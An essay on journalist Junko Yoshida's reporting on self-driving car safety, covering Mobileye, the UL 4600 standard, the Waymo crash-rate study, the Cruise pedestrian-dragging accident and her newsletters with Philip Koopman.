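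Yoshida thought the exercise urgent because Mobileye had announced in September 2020 that the Chinese carmaker Geely would use its surround-camera system. Shashua (2020), in *Why the Geely Auto Group Win is a Game Changer*, presented the deal as the reward for getting the technology right first. Yoshida wrote that this was the first time anyone had aimed hardware and software intended for self-driving cars at consumer cars with driver assistance. Any weakness in the test cars' perception might therefore reach ordinary owners, who are not trained as test drivers and may trust a system too much, as the Tesla crash had shown. Two years later, according to Intel's *Geely Holding Group Expands Mobileye Collaboration* (2022), more than 40,000 of the cars were on the road, but the software update that would unlock the system's full capabilities was still to come.

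Yoshida ended her article by thanking Mobileye for being bold enough to let the public examine so much. The company published its account of the article as favourable publicity, which was partly fair. But she had also found faults in a film that Mobileye released to show how well its car drove.

### Standards and the safety case

A carmaker can't prove safety with video footage, so engineers turn to standards. ISO 26262, the standard Iandola found too narrow, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. Yoshida (2019) explained in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* that a car with sound hardware and bug-free software can still fail because its designers didn't foresee a situation or its sensors can't cope with one. A companion standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), addresses such failures. Kurt Shuler of the chip-technology company Arteris told her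 that SOTIF was useful and necessary but not sufficient.

A year later, in *AV come together right now over safety*, Yoshida (2020) counted close to ten safety initiatives. Companies that had once raced to build a dominant platform were now serving on committees together because they had badly underestimated the step from Level 2 to Level 3 and beyond. She wrote that the industry was "perhaps" finally coming together.

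Her doubt was sensible, although nearly everyone she quoted was promoting their own initiative. Jack Weast of Intel, for example, chaired a group that was writing a standard for how automated cars make decisions. Mobileye already had its own model for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The model uses formulas to define things like a safe following distance, and it can check the commands that learned software produces. Weast had approached Yoshida to talk about the model, according to an EE Times podcast.

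The article ends by introducing UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published in April 2020. Philip Koopman, who led the technical work on it and later joined the advisory board of Yoshida's publication, told her that the standard was a guide to building a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a general claim, for example that a robotaxi is safe enough for the streets of one city. The developer then divides this into narrower claims, for example that the car detects people who cross outside a crosswalk, and supports each with tests, analysis or data.

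The standard's 281 pages mostly list things a developer might forget. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* mentions lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Developers can choose any sensors and software they like, and can skip items that are irrelevant to their vehicle. An independent assessor then checks their safety argument.

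Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and doesn't cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk. Two companies could both satisfy it and have very different crash rates. Work on the standard grew out of a talk given a month after the Uber crash in Tempe, but it wouldn't have covered that car, which was a test car with a human supervisor.

The public also sees little of the result. The assessor may work for the developer, and Koopman said that only "the people in the room" would know about the approval. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that developers don't have to publish anything from the safety case. This protects trade secrets and may make engineers more candid about weak points. But a reporter checking a company's claims can learn less from a confidential safety case than from Mobileye's films.

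### The crash record by 2026

Outsiders can now check one claim, that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on just two crashes. Across the four cities, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

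The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. During the study period, NHTSA required companies to report even trivial contacts, whereas people never report about half of their crashes. So the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Differences in counting may explain why UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* gives rates of 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional cars.

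The judgments were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to reverse the finding. The researchers counted doubtful cases as crashes, and Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if they had wrongly discarded about 140 of the other 308 incidents. Waymo's own researchers had reached a similar result in 2024, finding a crash rate 55 percent lower over 7.1 million miles. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage figures.

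The figures are much weaker evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to correct for this. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating that average doesn't make a car "safe".

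The study provides much of what Riches found missing in 2017, a failure rate for Waymo's cars that people can compare with the rate for human drivers. People still have to decide what rate is acceptable. Riches also wanted proof before a car goes into service, and crash statistics are available only afterwards. The statistics also do not answer Yoshida's 2018 questions about perception and explanation, because they show how often a car crashes but not how it reached its decisions.

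Even the basic comparison is impossible for other companies. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, but the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate without its mileage. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, keep one clear record per crash and stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions. They also warn that reading every report by hand won't remain possible as the fleets grow.

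## The Ojo-Yoshida Report and her independent newsletter

In September 2021 Yoshida and Bolaji Ojo launched the *Ojo-Yoshida Report*. CMP had named Ojo business editor of *EE Times* when it promoted Yoshida in 2007. At the new publication, Yoshida was editor-in-chief, while Ojo was managing editor and publisher and ran the business side. They planned a weekly newsletter for subscribers, along with podcasts, video debates and reports on single issues.

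The founders wanted to cover the consequences of technology, management decisions and globalisation, including unintended ones. Their first issue was about "The Geopolitics of TSMC". The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of the world's most advanced ones, on an island that China claims. A chip shortage had just held up factories around the world, so covering TSMC also meant covering governments and jobs.

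In the Ojo-Yoshida Report's launch announcement, Ojo complained that the volume of information and the pressure of time force reporters "to take corporate claims at face value". Yoshida knew the problem firsthand, since she had become editor of *EE Times* just as CMP put online news ahead of the weekly edition. A weekly newsletter gave the two of them more time to check what companies told them.

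### Who paid for it

The founders also promised that the newsletter would be "independent from corporate control and vested interests". The promise was pointed because both had worked at *EE Times*, which by then belonged to a parts distributor. Subscriptions supported the promise, because a publication that depends on them has to please its readers more than its advertisers.

By the end of 2024, the business looked more like the ones Ojo and Yoshida had come from. The Ojo-Yoshida Report (2024) had a sales director for advertising and sponsorship. It had started two conferences that year, one on the semiconductor business and one on the life cycle of electronic products, and it planned four more for 2025. Ojo said the new programmes would give companies the analysis and advice "they require to do a better job". UBM had moved *EE Times* in the same direction years earlier. It is unclear how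 much of the Report's income came from sponsors.

The publication also had a corporate shareholder, the French market-research firm Yole Group. In the same December 2024 announcement, Ojo called it "a minority investor" and thanked it for its "continued" support, so the investment was older than the announcement, but its exact date is uncertain. The 2021 launch announcement named no investors.

Yole's founder, Jean-Christophe Eloy, had been on the Report's editorial advisory board from the start. He was president in June 2022, when the company announced its new structure in Yole Group's *Yole Développement and System Plus Consulting combine their expertise* (2022). Yole Group's *Yole Finance*, a page online in May 2024, lists him as chief executive. He was therefore very probably in charge when Yole invested, whichever year that was. Yole had no outside shareholders of its own at the time;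 DIGITIMES (2026) reported that it first took outside capital in September 2026.

A minority stake doesn't give an investor control, so the first half of the promise seems to have held, but the second half is harder to defend. Yole Group sells research to companies and investors in the semiconductor and electronics industries, and says its business rests on "mutual trust" with the major companies there. The Report covered those companies, so a critical story could annoy one of its investor's customers. The founders had also called their advisory board independent, which no longer fitted Eloy if he kept his seat after Yole invested. Readers of the Report therefore had much the same reason for caution as readers of *EE Times* under Arrow, although the Report did disclose the stake and none of this is evidence that Yole influenced a story.

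### The Cruise accident

Philip Koopman, who also sat on the advisory board, appeared in the Report's coverage of automated cars. In a video podcast, he explained to Yoshida and Ojo the San Francisco accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. He linked to the podcast in his June 2024 blog post, *Five views into the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a technical account of the accident, draws on a two-part investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had treated regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed that part with California's utilities commission that January. The other part was an engineering analysis of the crash. Koopman combined the timelines from both.

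At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light with nobody inside. A Nissan with a human driver waited in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman then stepped into that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
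|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and walks on into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic stops her | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer orders it to steer and brake | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 |
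| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them. The robotaxi's camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, and within a second the software had stopped tracking her reliably. When the robotaxi finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the road.

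Its next mistake, which alarmed people more, was to classify the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact it makes sense to clear the road, so the car began to pull over. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be objectively minimal.

One of the robotaxi's side cameras had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. Her body held the car back until a wheel spun, and the system responded to the loss of grip by slowing to a stop. If it hadn't, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. She survived with severe injuries.

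### What Koopman concluded from it

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers emphasised that none of this would have happened if the Nissan's driver, who fled, hadn't hit her first. Koopman called this "narrowly true". Other people will always make mistakes near a robotaxi, and it has to respond sensibly to nearly all of them. Some Cruise employees thought it absurd to expect the car to keep track of a person through such a collision, and the lawyers recorded the phrase "insane hypothetical".

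That defence is partly persuasive for the robotaxi's first impact. The woman was in its lane for less than 0.8 seconds before it hit her, and many human drivers wouldn't have reacted in time. But companies advertise robotaxis as reacting faster than people, and according to the engineering analysis, this one would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. The defence isn't persuasive at all for the dragging. Cruise's own investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

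Koopman judged the first impact differently before he had these details. In his October 2023 blog post *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Injuries*, he wrote that expecting the car to predict the Nissan's collision was "asking a lot", and that it was too late to stop by the time the woman landed in front of the robotaxi. The investigation showed that he was too generous on the second point, and it weakened the first because the software already had both paths. He had also thought a remote operator might have ordered the car to pull over, but the car did so by itself.

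Koopman's most practical recommendation, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), is that a robotaxi that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a person to confirm that it is safe to move. The Cruise car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise could also have kept safety drivers in the cars while it was still developing them. A stationary car blocks the road, and other drivers may run into it. But waiting is far easier for the software than recognising a person under the car, which Cruise's software failed to do. The software would still have to detect that the car had probably hit someone.

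He also wanted better software, so that a robotaxi would treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to itself and keep accounting for a person after its sensors lost sight of them. The engineering analysis had found no failed part and no software fault. The design didn't cover the situation, the kind of gap Yoshida had described in 2019 when she wrote about the limits of ISO 26262.

Cruise then made things much worse. Its remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco didn't work it out until early the next morning. The company then did not volunteer the information to regulators. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that the department accused Cruise of withholding footage. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and it cut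 its workforce by 24 percent.

Cruise had also blacked out part of its crash report to NHTSA as confidential business information. Koopman inferred that the hidden words described the dragging, and he didn't see how that could be a business secret.

Koopman advised the publication whose two journalists interviewed him, so the conversation was hardly a hostile setting for his views. He had also testified for plaintiffs suing Toyota. *Philip Koopman*, a profile by the Boston broadcaster GBH, describes him as a consultant and the originator of UL 4600, so he has a professional interest in stricter safety engineering. Still, his account is easier to check than Michael Barr's account of Toyota's software was in 2013. Koopman gives page numbers for his claims, and the most damaging facts come from investigators Cruise had hired.

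### Her departure and a new name

Yoshida left about three years after the launch. The announcement of 17 December 2024 mainly covered expansion, including new podcasts and a website on space, aviation and defence, and gave no reason for her departure. Ojo wished her well "in her new endeavors" and thanked her for helping the Report get off to a great start.

Mike Markowitz, a former engineer who had edited *EDN*, succeeded her on 2 January 2025. He had recently left the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, where he was a director of communications. Like the publisher *EE Times* hired from a chipmaker in 2006, he moved straight from a company to a publication that covered its industry.

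Markowitz held the post for about four months. On 8 May 2025 the Report became TechSplicit (2025), with Ojo as publisher and editor-in-chief and Markowitz as editor-at-large. It kept the phrase about intended and unintended consequences. Its announcement described Ojo as "founder" and left Yoshida out. The announcement listed stories on Nvidia's troubles in China and President Trump's tariffs as examples of recent work, so TechSplicit continued the kind of coverage that began with the first issue, on TSMC. Yoshida continued her reporting on cars elsewhere.

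### Junko's Tech Probe

Yoshida publishes the newsletter Junko's Tech Probe on Substack and also writes for other publications, according to the Embedded Vision Summit. *Junko Yoshida*, from AutoSens, another industry conference, gives her title as editor in chief, though the staff is small. Reletter's directory entry, *Junko's Tech Probe*, lists two other authors: the novelist and journalist David Benjamin, who had also written for the Ojo-Yoshida Report, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people behave with automated technology.

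The newsletter comes out about twice a week and had reached 104 issues by early 2026. Yoshida writes mostly about cars, but she still covers component news, such as STMicroelectronics' attempt to revive a short-range radio technology. All the issues are free, so anyone can read them, but she gives up the subscription income that was supposed to keep the Ojo-Yoshida Report independent. The directory SideStack put the newsletter at more than 1,000 free subscribers in mid-2026, a small fraction of *EE Times*' old readership.

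Around March 2026 she and Koopman started a second free newsletter, and they had put out 26 issues by June, according to Reletter's *Phil & Junko on AV Safety* (AV stands for autonomous vehicle). On each subject they both write an essay and then record a podcast, sometimes with a guest. In Koopman and Yoshida's *Safety First with Peter Norton*, they and their guest, a historian, compare how America regulates cars, aircraft and drugs.

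By then, Koopman had been her contributor, source, adviser and co-author. The partnership gives her weekly access to an engineer's knowledge. It also makes her less able to question him as a reporter would, which matters when they call for independent assessment and for companies to follow safety standards. Koopman is open about his own interest, and the description of his newsletter mentions both UL 4600 and his consulting.

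### Arguments about robotaxis in 2026

Her newsletters' main argument in 2026 was that a low crash rate isn't enough. Yoshida put it into a headline that summer, after a conference on automated transport in San Diego: "AV Is No Longer about Car Crashes. It's About Behaving". Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, set it out at length. They want robotaxi companies to

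1. define safety broadly,
2. earn trust by explaining what went wrong,
3. be open about what people do and what the computer does,
4. plan for rare situations, and
5. respect the limits of both people and machines.

Under the first rule, they write that nobody yet has enough data to know whether robotaxis save lives. They add that statistics wouldn't win over the public anyway, because people hear that robotaxis are safer than human drivers and then watch one drive into floodwater or past a stopped school bus. Koopman and Yoshida's podcast page, *Defining Safe Enough for AVs*, lists further requirements. Robotaxis shouldn't drive recklessly, shift risk onto vulnerable people or block fire trucks, and someone should be accountable when they break the rules of the road.

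Koopman and Yoshida's best example, in *Mid-Summer News*, was a power cut in San Francisco. The city's emergency department disclosed that it had called Waymo 31 times and that the company had kept one dispatcher on hold for nearly an hour. Stranded robotaxis blocked fire trucks, including one on its way to the substation where the power cut had started, and badly delayed an ambulance. Such delays could easily kill someone, but a count of crashes would miss them.

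The companies reply that crashes are what injure people. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites Waymo's figure of 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers over 127 million miles. It also quotes David Zipper of MIT, who doubted that anyone yet knew how a robotaxi trip compared with an equivalent trip by a human driver. The IIHS crash study has since supported Waymo. Yoshida and Koopman called it encouraging but pointed out that it can't settle how many people robotaxis will kill. On injuries, at least, the evidence now favours Waymo more than their five rules suggest.

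The argument also faces a moral objection. If robotaxis hurt fewer people, holding them back because of embarrassing videos could leave more people injured. Koopman partly conceded this in a reply to a reader. He expects society to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, even though this isn't the best method "on a purely utilitarian basis". His prediction about public opinion may well be right, but it doesn't show that the public would be judging safety correctly. The argument is stronger where the bad behaviour is dangerous, as with the fire trucks, and there the regulator has moved towards it. NHTSA has warned companies about cars that get in the way of emergency crews, and it is working on driving tests for automated vehicles by 2028.

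The other big theme was the role of people behind the scenes. In *Robotaxis Aren't as Autonomous as They Seem*, published in May, Reimer (2026) objected to the word "autonomous". He wrote that it means self-governing, and that using it for robotaxis makes the technology sound more capable than it is and hides who is responsible when something goes wrong. He wanted attention on the whole system around the vehicle. Yoshida made a related complaint in June, in "AV Industry: Time to Reset, Redefine and Come Clean". She thought that a robotaxi business's success depended on how it handled edge cases, and that companies weren't candid about their remote staff.

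Yoshida and Koopman care less than Reimer about whether a robotaxi that needs help can be called truly autonomous. They consider the question "beside the point" as long as companies admit that people are involved and design the work properly. Remote staff need time to understand a situation, get bored when nothing happens, and make mistakes. By that summer, Tesla had had three crashes, at speeds of up to 9 miles an hour, while remote operators were driving its cars.

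In 2016, after the fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Yoshida asked how the industry should deal with such rare situations. Ten years later, she and Koopman answered that no company will ever find them all. They argued that a car should instead recognise when it can't handle a situation, reach a temporarily safe position and call for help from people with the skill and authority to resolve it.

That sounds right, but the Cruise accident in San Francisco shows how hard it is to do. The robotaxi's software didn't detect that the situation was unusual. It classified the collision as an ordinary side impact and ran the routine for one, and the remote staff connected too late to stop it. A company that follows the fourth rule still has to build a car that can detect when it has misclassified a situation, and Yoshida and Koopman don't explain how.

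Koopman and Yoshida make a stronger case when they ask companies to show whether their repairs work. In a July piece in *Weekly News*, they criticised a pattern in which a company announces a solution, concedes further problems and ends up with a recall. They proposed a public record of each incident's cause, the steps taken and the results since. A company could publish this without solving the harder technical problems, and outsiders could then check its promises against its cars' later performance.
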